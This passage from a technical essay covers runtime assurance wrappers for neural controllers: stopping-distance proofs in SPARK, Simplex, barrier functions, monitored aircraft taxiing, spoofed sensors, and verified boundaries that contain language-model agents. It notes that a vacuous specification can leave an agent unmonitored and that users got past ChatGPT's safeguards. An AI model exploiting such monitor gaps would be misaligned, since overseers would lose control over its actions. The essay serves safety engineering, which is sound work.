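|---|---|---|
| Every command is between −4 and 2 | At the first bad command | Yes |
| The command changes by at most 0.5 per cycle | At the second of two commands | Yes, if it remembers the last command |
| The vehicle arrives within ten minutes | When the ten minutes are over | No, because it cannot stop the clock |
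| The vehicle eventually arrives | Never | No |
| The vehicle brakes equally early for people in dark and light clothes | Only when someone compares two runs | Not directly |

The contracts in SPARK correspond closely to this theory. Schneider describes an enforceable rule as a small machine that reads each step, updates its memory and accepts or rejects the step. In a wrapper, the memory is a variable such as `Current`, and the postcondition defines which steps the machine accepts. Some rules would need unlimited memory, though Schneider sees no sign that practical ones do.

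Arrival within ten minutes is formally a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone later. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program does not prevent a violation, because time continues to pass.

The requirement "the vehicle eventually arrives" is harder still to enforce. A vehicle that has stood at the roadside for ten hours may still arrive, so no finite history proves a violation. Ligatti and colleagues showed that monitors can enforce some requirements of this type if they can hold back a program's actions and release them later. Their example is a program that must eventually record an audit entry. The monitor lets the program continue as if its actions had taken effect, but withholds them until the program requests the entry, then releases everything at once. If the program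 never requests the entry, none of its actions take effect, which counts as acceptable.

This method does not work for a vehicle on a road, because a wrapper that withheld every command until the vehicle had arrived would keep it parked. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot hold back actions whose effect depends on when they happen, or actions that need a response from outside, such as an email that awaits a reply. Every acceleration command has both features. The wrapper could instead insert its own commands and drive to the destination, but then it would be a complete navigation system, and a closed road could still prevent it from arriving.

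A wrapper can, however, keep the destination reachable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing run-time filters mainly prevent collisions and similar local dangers, and proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves the mission feasible, for instance whether the remaining budget is enough for the remaining checkpoints. If a detour would leave too little battery charge to reach the destination, the wrapper can detect this before the vehicle sets off.

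A wrapper can't enforce requirements that compare several runs either, but for a different reason. It monitors only one run at a time. If the vehicle brakes 20 m before a pedestrian in dark clothes, the wrapper can't determine whether the vehicle would have braked at 25 m for someone in a light coat. Schneider's example is secrecy, which depends on whether an observer could infer a secret by comparing what the program does with what it would have done otherwise.

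A wrapper can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that implies the one it can't enforce. If the wrapper itself started to brake at 25 m for every radar echo, whatever the cameras showed, everyone the radar detected would get at least that much room. But the vehicle would also brake for road signs and drain covers. Schneider notes the extreme case, a rule that forbids every run. It would enforce any safety property, but the vehicle could never drive.

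### A collision within the limits

"The vehicle never hits the obstacle" is also a safety property, because a collision is a definite event. But stopping the program does not stop the vehicle, and even the best command can come too late to prevent a collision.

Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s, the obstacle is 30 m ahead, and the last command was 0. The network requests 0 for the first 20 cycles. It then brakes as fast as the change limit allows, with −0.5, −1.0 and so on down to −4:

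| Time | Next command | Speed | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 10.0 m/s | 30.0 m |
| 1.7 s | 0 | 10.0 m/s | 13.0 m |
| 1.8 s | 0 | 10.0 m/s | 12.0 m |
| 2.0 s | −0.5 m/s² | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m |
| 2.7 s | −4.0 m/s² | 8.6 m/s | 3.4 m |
| 3.1 s | Impact | 6.9 m/s | 0 m |

Every request is valid, fresh and plausible, every command is between −4 and 2, and no command differs from the previous one by more than 0.5. `Next_Command` satisfies its contract in every cycle. At 1.7 seconds, the baseline controller could still have stopped the vehicle before the obstacle, because full braking from 10 m/s takes 12.5 m and 13 m remained. After one more command of 0, it could no longer do so. A contract that rejected that command but accepted the seventeen identical ones before it would have to include the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

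## From limited commands to a vehicle that cannot collide

An ordinary request of 0, an instruction to coast, made this collision unavoidable. To reject such a request in time, the wrapper must calculate where the vehicle would be at the end of the cycle and whether full braking from there could still prevent a collision.

### The stopping-distance rule

Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, u the requested acceleration, T the length of a cycle and b the baseline controller's braking. If the wrapper accepts the request, the vehicle covers vT + uT²/2 during the cycle and ends it at speed v + uT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + uT)²/(2b). The wrapper may therefore accept the request only if

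```text
d ≥ vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2b)
```

and must otherwise brake at b.

At 10 m/s, a request for +2 m/s² would bring the vehicle 1.01 m closer to the obstacle and raise its speed to 10.2 m/s. It would then need 13.005 m to stop, so the threshold is 14.015 m. For a request of 0, the threshold is 13.5 m. In the example above, the wrapper would have accepted the request to coast at 14 m, rejected the next one at 13 m, and stopped the vehicle half a metre short of the obstacle.

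The rule works for any sequence of requests because d ≥ v²/(2b) is an invariant, meaning that the distance to the obstacle never falls below the stopping distance. Suppose it holds at the start of a cycle. If the wrapper accepts the request, the new distance is d − vT − uT²/2 and the new speed is v + uT. Moving the first two terms of the rule to the left-hand side gives the invariant for these new values. If the wrapper rejects the request, the vehicle brakes at b. Its distance to the obstacle and its stopping distance both shrink by vT − bT²/2, so the margin between them stays the same.

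The vehicle never reverses, so it is closest to the obstacle at the end of each cycle and cannot hit it between cycle ends. But the invariant has to hold at the start, because no wrapper can prevent a collision if the vehicle is already too close to stop.

The formula fails in one case, when the vehicle would stop before the cycle ends. Take a speed of 0.1 m/s and a request of −2 m/s². The vehicle stops after 2.5 mm, but the formula continues as if it then rolled backwards, and gives a threshold of 1.25 mm. The error is too small to matter on a road, but it is enough to make the proof fail. Prebet and colleagues treat this case separately in their highway proof and use the distance the vehicle needs to stop at the requested braking. In Ada, with both cases:

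```ada
T : constant Float := 0.1;   --  s
B : constant Float := 4.0;   --  m/s2

function Needed_Gap (V : Speed; U : Command) return Float is
  (if V + U * T < 0.0
   then V * V / (-2.0 * U)
   else V * T + U * T * T / 2.0
        + (V + U * T) * (V + U * T) / (2.0 * B));

function Safe_Command
  (U : Command; V : Speed; Gap : Distance) return Command
with
  Post => Safe_Command'Result =
    (if Gap >= Needed_Gap (V, U) then U else -B);
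```

The wrapper must apply this check last, after it limits the change in the command. Suppose the previous command was +2 and the network now requests −4, which is full braking. The limit on change turns the request into +1.5. If the wrapper ran the check before applying the limit, it would check full braking but send an acceleration.

### When a premise is false

The proof assumes that the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², that the measured distance is right, and that the override takes effect in the next cycle. There is no margin for error at the threshold. A vehicle that starts 14.015 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, accelerates at +2 m/s² for one cycle and then brakes will stop exactly at the obstacle. The table shows the same manoeuvre with one assumption false at a time. The impact speed is the square root of v² − 2 × braking × distance.

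| What is wrong | Speed when braking starts | Distance left | Actual braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2 m/s | 13.005 m | 4 m/s² | 0 |
| The brakes reach only 3 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 13.005 m | 3 m/s² | 5.1 m/s |
| The sensor overstates the distance by 1 m | 10.2 m/s | 12.005 m | 4 m/s² | 2.8 m/s |
| The override comes one cycle late | 10.4 m/s | 11.975 m | 4 m/s² | 3.5 m/s |

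Weak brakes have the largest effect because they act over the whole stop. A learned detector could supply the wrong distance, and a program that misses its deadline could delay the override. GNATprove reports no errors in any of these cases because the code is the same in every row.

It would also miss a mistake in the rule itself. A developer might forget that the vehicle keeps moving during the cycle and write `Gap >= Stopping_Distance (V, B)`. This version passes the same run-time checks as the correct one. At 12.5 m and 10 m/s it accepts a request for +2 m/s², and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.5 m/s. The effect is much like that of a late override, because the code checks where the vehicle is instead of where it will be. GNATprove would also prove the postcondition if the developer copied the wrong formula into it.

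### Simplex and the recoverable region

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller, a baseline controller and a rule for switching between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The difficulty is switching to the baseline controller early enough, because it can recover the vehicle from only some states.

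Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region as the largest set of safe states that the machine never leaves under the baseline controller. For the example vehicle, the region is all states with d ≥ v²/(2b). The stopping-distance rule checks whether the vehicle would still be in this region after the next cycle. The paper also describes a simpler test that assumes the worst possible request instead of checking the actual one. With that test, the example wrapper would require 14.015 m at 10 m/s, so it would reject a harmless request to coast at 13.8 m.

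The boundary of the recoverable region is hard to calculate for machines with more complicated motion. Nesti and colleagues approximated it with an ellipsoid for a pendulum that must balance upright. For a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they found it difficult to write equations that cover every dangerous situation, so they set limits on its speed and distance from nearby obstacles. Such limits are easy to write down, but they do not by themselves show that the baseline controller can always stop in time.

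The architecture also needs a rule for handing control back. Suppose the network in the example keeps requesting 0 while the wrapper brakes from 13 m. The margin over the stopping distance stays at half a metre. After 1.3 seconds, the speed has dropped to 4.8 m/s, and coasting for one cycle would use only 0.48 m of the margin. The wrapper therefore releases the brakes for a tenth of a second, then brakes again until the vehicle stops. This is safe but unpleasant, and Phan and colleagues avoided it in their simulated rover by using a stricter condition for handing control back. At top speed, the baseline controller took over when an obstacle was closer than about 0.4 m and kept control until the nearest one was at least 0.8 m away.

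Switching is also abrupt, since one request that barely fails the check leads to full braking. One alternative is to blend the two controllers, giving the baseline more weight as the vehicle approaches the boundary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, consider blended controllers hard to certify, because the two sets of commands can cancel each other out.

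Safety filters offer another alternative, often with the help of a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is zero on the boundary of the safe region and positive inside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit gets stricter as h approaches zero:

```text
rate of change of h ≥ −α h
```

The constant α determines how cautious the filter is. For the vehicle, h can be the margin d − v²/(2b). The distance shrinks at rate v, and v²/(2b) changes at rate vu/b, so the condition becomes u ≤ b(αh/v − 1). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter permits:

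| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 m | 15 m | +2 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

The filter starts to slow the vehicle much earlier than the stopping-distance rule does, but it brakes gently. With a larger α, it would brake later and harder. The condition assumes that the command can change continuously, so a filter that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.

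With a single command, the filter only has to choose the smaller of two numbers. With several, it usually has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle to find the commands closest to the request. Jäger and colleagues point out that this problem may have no solution when the motors are at their limits, and that guaranteeing an answer in time is difficult for some kinds of motion. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which wears out the actuators. Finding a valid barrier function for complicated machines with limited motor power is still an open problem.

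### Proofs about motion

The argument for Claim 3 mixes facts about a program with facts about a moving vehicle, and no single tool covers all of it:

| Part of the argument | How to establish it |
|---|---|
| The wrapper's arithmetic raises no run-time error | GNATprove |
| The wrapper sends the request if the formula holds, and −4 otherwise | GNATprove, from the postcondition |
| The invariant survives every cycle, given the equations for distance and speed | Algebra, by hand or in a prover |
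| The equations describe the motion, including the time between decisions | A prover for continuous motion, such as KeYmaera X, or PVS with a suitable extension |
| The real vehicle brakes, reacts and measures as the model assumes | Measurements and tests |

A developer could do the algebra in SPARK as a lemma about exact numbers. But SPARK cannot express that the distance changes continuously at a rate given by the speed, because a program's state changes only when a statement runs.

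KeYmaera X uses a logic in which one step of a program can be a differential equation. The model in the highway proof is a loop. In each round, the controller chooses an acceleration, or brakes if its choice fails a safety check, and then the cars move for at most T seconds. Because the controller may choose any acceleration that passes the check, the proof covers every possible controller, including a neural network. Prebet and colleagues proved that two cars in one lane always stay at least a car's length apart, even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can at any moment. The controlled car's reaction time and braking power may vary within known limits. If the car in front is stationary, the main case of their check reduces to the stopping-distance rule above, plus a car's length. Once people had found the invariant, KeYmaera X checked the proof for driving behind another car in about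 15 seconds.

PVS is a general-purpose theorem prover, and a team at NASA's Langley Research Center extended it with the same logic. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general rule for Simplex designs. Translated to the example vehicle, it requires three proofs:

1. At the start, the vehicle has not hit anything and is in the recoverable region.
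2. Any controller that the wrapper checks at least every T seconds leaves the vehicle without a collision and still in the recoverable region.
3. From any state in that region, braking never leads to a collision.

The team applied the rule to a vehicle driven toward a wall by an unknown controller with limited acceleration. While working out the proof, they discovered that safety required a limit on the time between checks.

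In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues then applied the rule to drones, including one that follows another at a safe distance. But the formula printed in the paper makes the switching distance too short. For a follower at 10 m/s, a stationary leader, braking of 4 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, it gives 12.48 m beyond the minimum separation. Braking alone takes 12.5 m, and the follower covers another metre before the next check. The formula in the team's proof files may well be different, but if a developer copied the printed one into SPARK, GNATprove would report no errors even though the drone would be unsafe.

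ModelPlex, a technique built into KeYmaera X, removes this copying step. It derives a formula from the proved model by further proof steps. The formula relates the sensor readings to the controller's decision, and if it is true for the actual numbers, the model permits the decision and the safety proof covers it. A wrapper can evaluate the formula in every cycle without using any information about the network.

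The derived formula still applies to real numbers, but the code rounds its results. Single-precision values near 14 m are about a millionth of a metre apart, and `Needed_Gap` rounds several times, so its result could be a few millionths of a metre too small. The vehicle would then touch the obstacle at less than a centimetre per second. The error does not build up, because every cycle starts from new measurements. Even at 60 m/s, where the threshold is about 450 m, the error stays below a millimetre, so the developer can cover it by adding 0.001 m to the needed gap. Proving that this is enough requires comparing the code's result with exact arithmetic, as Dross and Kanig did for their weighted average. A hand-written SPARK wrapper needs its own proof that the machine's arithmetic is correct, whereas VeriPhy, a tool that generates monitoring code from ModelPlex formulas, includes one.

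### The ABZ highway study

Prebet and colleagues developed their proof for a challenge set by the ABZ 2025 conference, which supplied a written specification and a highway simulator. They trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons to choose between braking, coasting and accelerating, and tested it in two ways. A monitor replaced every rejected action with braking. A shield instead picked the action that the network rated highest among those that passed the check. Each test consisted of 1,000 simulated drives that started in the recoverable region. Prebet and colleagues report these average rewards, where a higher number means better driving by the simulator's own measure:

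| Car in front | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's normal driver | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Makes an emergency stop | 5.44, crashes in 99.6% of drives | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In normal traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, and no crashes occurred even without it. It had to assume that the car in front might brake at any moment, which the simulated drivers rarely did. The shield did not reduce the reward in normal traffic, because it could let the car coast when the monitor would have braked.

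The network crashed so often in the second test because it had trained in a simulator that made collisions too easy to avoid. The simulated drivers follow a model that traffic researchers designed to study congestion, and they almost never brake hard. The simulator also gave the controlled car full braking power every time, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

Other mismatches affected the safety check. In the simulator's default settings, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by one step instead of applying the brakes. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. The proof does not apply to such a car, so the team changed the settings and trained a new network. The simulator also produced speeds outside the specified range, at which the shield would have switched off. The team had to widen the range and drop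 most of a second check on whether the traffic moved as the model predicts.

The team also found 221 simulated crashes in which the car braked fully from a state that was safe according to the proof. The simulator caused these crashes because it calculates motion in short steps, and they disappeared when the team made the steps shorter. Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can also be wrong where the simulation is right. On a real road, if the model didn't match the vehicle, the wrapper would enforce a rule that didn't fit that vehicle.

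### Trials on simulated and real machines

The early trials with neural networks took place in simulation, where the model and the machine can match exactly. Phan and colleagues sent a rover across a field of 12 obstacles from 10,000 random starting points. The baseline controller took over in 456 of these runs and stayed in control for an average of about 16 seconds in each, because it had to stop the rover, turn it in a random safe direction and drive it slowly away from the obstacle.

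Phan and colleagues used that time to retrain the network, penalising it for the requests that had triggered the switch. In 1,000 test runs of the network on its own, retraining cut the number with an unrecoverable request from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. How the wrapper takes part in training greatly affects the result. In a separate experiment with a pendulum, networks trained on the safe actions that had replaced their unsafe ones made an unrecoverable request in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own unsafe actions made none.

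Two years later, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the baseline controller can be unverified. In each cycle, the baseline controller proposes a complete plan that begins with the untrusted controller's command and should end in a permanently safe state, such as standing still. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and carries out the first command. If not, it continues with the plan it stored earlier. The machine therefore always has a checked plan to follow, provided that it had one at the start.

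In a test with 12 simulated robots crossing a circle, the checker rejected 10 plans. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. Another test simulated F-16 aircraft that used neural networks to avoid collisions. With three aircraft and no checker, two passed within 175 feet of each other. When the checker was added with a minimum distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet.

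Jäger and colleagues tested the approach on real hardware in 2026. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement. Its baseline controller was a simple steering rule with two settings, one slow and one fast. To provoke the wrapper, the team reversed the main controller's steering at random moments. The wrapper predicted the robot's position some number of 0.05-second cycles ahead and took over if the baseline controller could not have recovered from there. The largest deviations from the path were:

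| Cycles predicted ahead | Simulation that matches the model | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The stopping-distance rule predicts one cycle ahead. This was enough in 4,000 simulated runs that matched the model, but it failed badly on the real robot. In the model, the robot can change its speed and direction instantly, while a real robot takes time to respond and its wheels slip. Predicting further ahead made up for this, but the team found the right number of cycles by trial and error. With 10 cycles, 3 of 129 interventions on the real robot still ended in a violation. With 15 cycles, none of 70 did, but that result alone is compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent. The smaller deviations are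 better evidence that the longer prediction helps.

The team then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive the robot along an urban test track. The wrapper checked 12 cycles ahead. In three runs, the wrapper intervened about once per run, never for much more than a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. Three runs on one track are too few to estimate how often such a robot would leave its path in daily use.

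### What caution costs

The wrapper can tolerate all three faults in the earlier table if its designers plan for them. Suppose the example vehicle's designers assume braking of only 3 m/s², subtract 1 m from every measured distance, and allow for an override that comes a cycle late. The threshold for a request of +2 m/s² at 10 m/s then rises from 14 m to about 21 m. In most situations the brakes, sensor and timing are fine, and the extra 7 m only makes the vehicle brake earlier than it needs to.

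Mathematical methods can also make the wrapper more cautious than necessary. For complicated motion, they usually prove recovery for only part of the region where it is possible, so the wrapper overrides harmless requests. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by enlarging the proven region during operation. When the main controller is about to leave that region, a program tries to prove that the baseline controller could still recover. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the new states to the region and lets the main controller continue.

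They tested this on a simulated racing car with a conventional main controller. In 15,000 cycles, or seven and a half laps, the baseline controller took over 123 to 268 times, depending on how many states each proof tried to cover. Proofs that covered more states at once failed more often, but the program needed fewer of them. A single proof takes up to a second, which is too long when a decision is due every 0.1 seconds. The method therefore suits recurring situations, such as the bends of a racetrack, where the program can reuse earlier results.

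Jäger and colleagues instead computed a separate recoverable region in advance for each range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes for each setting of the baseline controller. While the robot drives, the wrapper combines only the regions for the bends just ahead, so a sharp bend elsewhere on the route does not restrict the robot on a straight stretch. Combining the regions took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

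The example vehicle could use the same idea for its brakes, with a threshold of 14.0 m on a dry road and 18.4 m on a wet one. It would then need a sensor that can tell a wet road from a dry one. If the sensor reported a dry road when the road was wet, the vehicle could again hit the obstacle at 5.1 m/s.

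## Hazards the wrapper cannot measure

The stopping-distance rule takes the distance to the obstacle as given. If the vehicle uses a camera, a second neural network has to find the obstacle in the image and estimate its distance, and Claim 3 holds only when that network is right. Overstating the distance by 1 m can cause a collision at 2.8 m/s. If the network misses the obstacle, the wrapper receives the distance to whatever lies behind it, perhaps hundreds of metres, and lets every request through.

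Suppose the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 encounters, and the vehicle has 50 encounters an hour. On average, the wrapper will fail to protect the vehicle in one encounter every 200 hours, no matter what anyone has proved about the wrapper. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have five unprotected encounters an hour. Not all of these end in a collision, because the controller may brake without the wrapper's help, but a controller that uses the same detector will miss the obstacle too.

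A postcondition can relate the command to the variable `Gap`, but no contract can relate the command to the true distance, because no variable in the program contains that distance.

Even the miss rate takes a lot of testing to establish. If testers see no miss in 30,000 independent encounters, or 600 hours of driving, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. The result applies only while later encounters resemble the tested ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, which would make later encounters different.

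### Taxiing by camera

Boeing's experimental Deep Taxi system uses a camera and a neural network to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network of this kind that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The main hazard is that the aircraft rolls off the side of the runway.

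Collins Aerospace surrounded the network with monitors that estimate the aircraft's position by conventional means. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three:

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance from the centreline | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the GPS velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to reset the GPS position |
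| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A sensor that reads 0.01 m/s² too high puts the position off by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

One component selects the monitor with the highest confidence. Another, the contingency manager, uses the current and predicted positions to command normal speed, a slowdown or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. The design calls for generating both components from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

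The team tested the design with deliberately badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

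The monitors are also not fully independent of the network. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden centreline markings among the possible causes of a runway departure in such a system. Snow on the markings could cause errors in the network and the vision monitor at the same time, though not in the GPS or inertial monitor.

A team from NASA, the contractor KBR and Boeing instead used R2U2, a monitor that checks rules about how signals change over time. One rule raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) first used a flight simulator to find when a taxiing network fails. The network performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Images from earlier in the day were darker than its training images, and by 3 pm the aircraft cast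 a visible shadow on the runway.

The team also simulated dirt on the lens with a black square. The square did no harm in most parts of the image, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. The monitor therefore compares the position of any dirt with a map of the sensitive regions, so that it does not shut the network off for every speck.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a later version with a second network that is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can switch to this network when dirt appears in a bad place, or to a conventional fallback if neither network is good enough. The monitor also restricts the system to operating between 9 am and 2:30 pm.

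One safety rule in this version forbids the aircraft from being near the right edge and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds, but the rule takes the aircraft's position from the network. If the aircraft is 12 m right of the centreline and the network's estimate is 0, the rule detects no violation. GPS supplies only the starting position and the speed along the runway, and He and Schumann do not treat it as verified. The Collins design is stronger on this point because its monitors calculate the position without the network. Both R2U2 papers measure how the networks fail, but neither measures how well the switch prevents runway departures.

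### What the remedies guarantee

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two components each fail independently at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. If the example vehicle adds a radar that independently misses one obstacle in 1,000, the camera and radar together miss one in 10 million, or one unprotected encounter every 200,000 hours.

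This guarantee depends heavily on the two sensors failing independently. If heavy spray causes one in 100 of the camera's misses and always blinds the radar too, an unprotected encounter occurs about every 18,000 hours. A wrapper that uses the shorter of the two distances also reacts to false alarms from either sensor, so the vehicle brakes unnecessarily more often.

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input resembles the training data. In the Collins design, one helps decide when the aircraft may resume after a slow or halt command. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes detectors that work by ranking and tests them on airport images and other data. Such a detector scores how strange each new image is and compares that score with the scores of, say, 999 ordinary images. It raises an alarm if the new image ranks among the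 10 strangest of the 1,000.

The ranking guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent for ordinary images. At ten images a second, that could still mean 360 false alarms an hour, so a practical detector has to combine several images before it reacts. The ranking gives no such guarantee for the images that matter most, which are strange images that the detector passes and ordinary images that the obstacle detector misreads.

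Conformal prediction uses the same ranking to bound an error. Suppose engineers record 999 encounters in which they know the true distance, and note the detector's largest overestimate in each. The 990th smallest of these errors is 0.8 m. In a new encounter under the same conditions, the error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds 0.8 m is at most 1 per cent, no matter how the detector works. The wrapper can subtract 0.8 m from every distance the detector reports.

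The 1 per cent is an average over all encounters. If 5 per cent of them are in fog, the error could exceed 0.8 m in 16 per cent of the foggy encounters and 0.2 per cent of the rest. A vehicle that spends a whole day in fog would then have much less protection than average.

Rare errors are harder to bound. To reduce the chance of an error exceeding the margin to one in 10,000, conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 recorded encounters. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest recorded error. If the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that the recordings include a complete miss. The margin could then be hundreds of metres, and the wrapper would hardly let the vehicle move. Conformal prediction is therefore useful when reported distances are somewhat wrong, but it does little about obstacles that the detector never reports.

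### Deceived sensors

All these probabilities assume that errors occur by chance, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. Suppose someone sends false echoes to the vehicle's laser scanner, which then reports 40 m when the obstacle is 13 m away. The controller requests 0, and the wrapper accepts because it requires only 13.5 m for this request at 10 m/s. The vehicle then hits the obstacle, even though the code has all the properties that GNATprove proved.

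Aircraft collision-avoidance systems are exposed to the same kind of attack. The most common one, TCAS, locates other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them and issues instructions to pilots to climb or descend. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which covers control barrier functions on an F-16, cites a 2024 security paper on wireless attacks against TCAS.

The wrapper can check whether successive readings are consistent. At 10 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 1 m per cycle, so a jump from 14 m to 40 m is suspicious. But an attacker who adds 27 m to every reading from the start would pass this test. Selecting the sensor with the highest reported confidence may not help, because a forged signal can look very precise. If the wrapper uses the shortest distance from three different kinds of sensor, an attacker has to spoof all three to hide an obstacle, but only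 one to make the vehicle stop unnecessarily.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Such a sensor could cryptographically sign its readings so that nobody could alter them undetected on the way to the wrapper, but it would also sign a reading based on a false echo.

### Agents that act through text

A wrapper can also restrict a software agent, a language model that carries out tasks by requesting actions such as payments or emails. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a verified boundary of this kind, whose guarantee does not depend on the model's goals. In SPARK, the boundary for an agent that pays invoices might include this procedure:

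```ada
procedure Pay (To : Account; Pence : Natural) with
  Pre => Is_Approved (To)
    and then Pence <= 50_000
    and then Pence <= 200_000 - Spent_Today;
```

The wrapper tests each request, and GNATprove proves that the wrapper never calls `Pay` unless the account is on the approved list, the amount is at most £500 and the day's total stays within £2,000. This holds for any text the model might produce, provided the agent has no other way to move money. *Containment Verification* makes the same requirement for every external effect.

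The paper also reports that such a proof can mislead. A specification can pass the verifier and all three of the framework's additional checks even when part of the safety condition is vacuous, which leaves the running agent unmonitored. The paper proposes also checking that every safety condition applies to at least one situation the agent can reach.

If the same agent writes to customers, a wrapper can limit the length of each email, the number sent per day and the recipients, but it can't determine whether an email is misleading. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation from its scope because judging them requires interpreting the text.

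Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) explains why a formal definition is hard to find. The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on what the recipient does with it, such as posting it online or using it in a speech, so the developer would have to model an unknown number of unknown readers. Checking each statement for truth would not be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

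A second language model could judge the emails, but it would be another learned detector with its own miss rate. A safer option is to restrict the agent to fixed sentences, such as "We received your payment of £120 on 3 March", and have the wrapper check the amount and date against the accounts. GNATprove could then prove that every such sentence agrees with the records. This restriction removes most of the flexibility that makes a language model useful.

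### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees for AI systems in general. Their proposal, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts that closely resemble the argument for Claim 3:

| Part | Purpose | In the example vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world | The equations for distance, speed and braking |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The vehicle never hits the obstacle |
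| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model | GNATprove for the code, KeYmaera X for the motion |

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. People had evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users still found ways around its safety measures within a day.

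Some specifications are hard to write. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. For other systems, it can help to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. For example, nobody can write down what counts as a correct detection in every image, but "no collision" is easy to define for a vehicle. The world model then has to allow for the detector's mistakes.

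According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 96.5 per cent for an hour of driving and less than 3 per cent for 100 hours. The real probability may be much higher, but a useful guarantee for long operation requires an extremely small ε and a justification for that value.

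### Critics and replies

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent.

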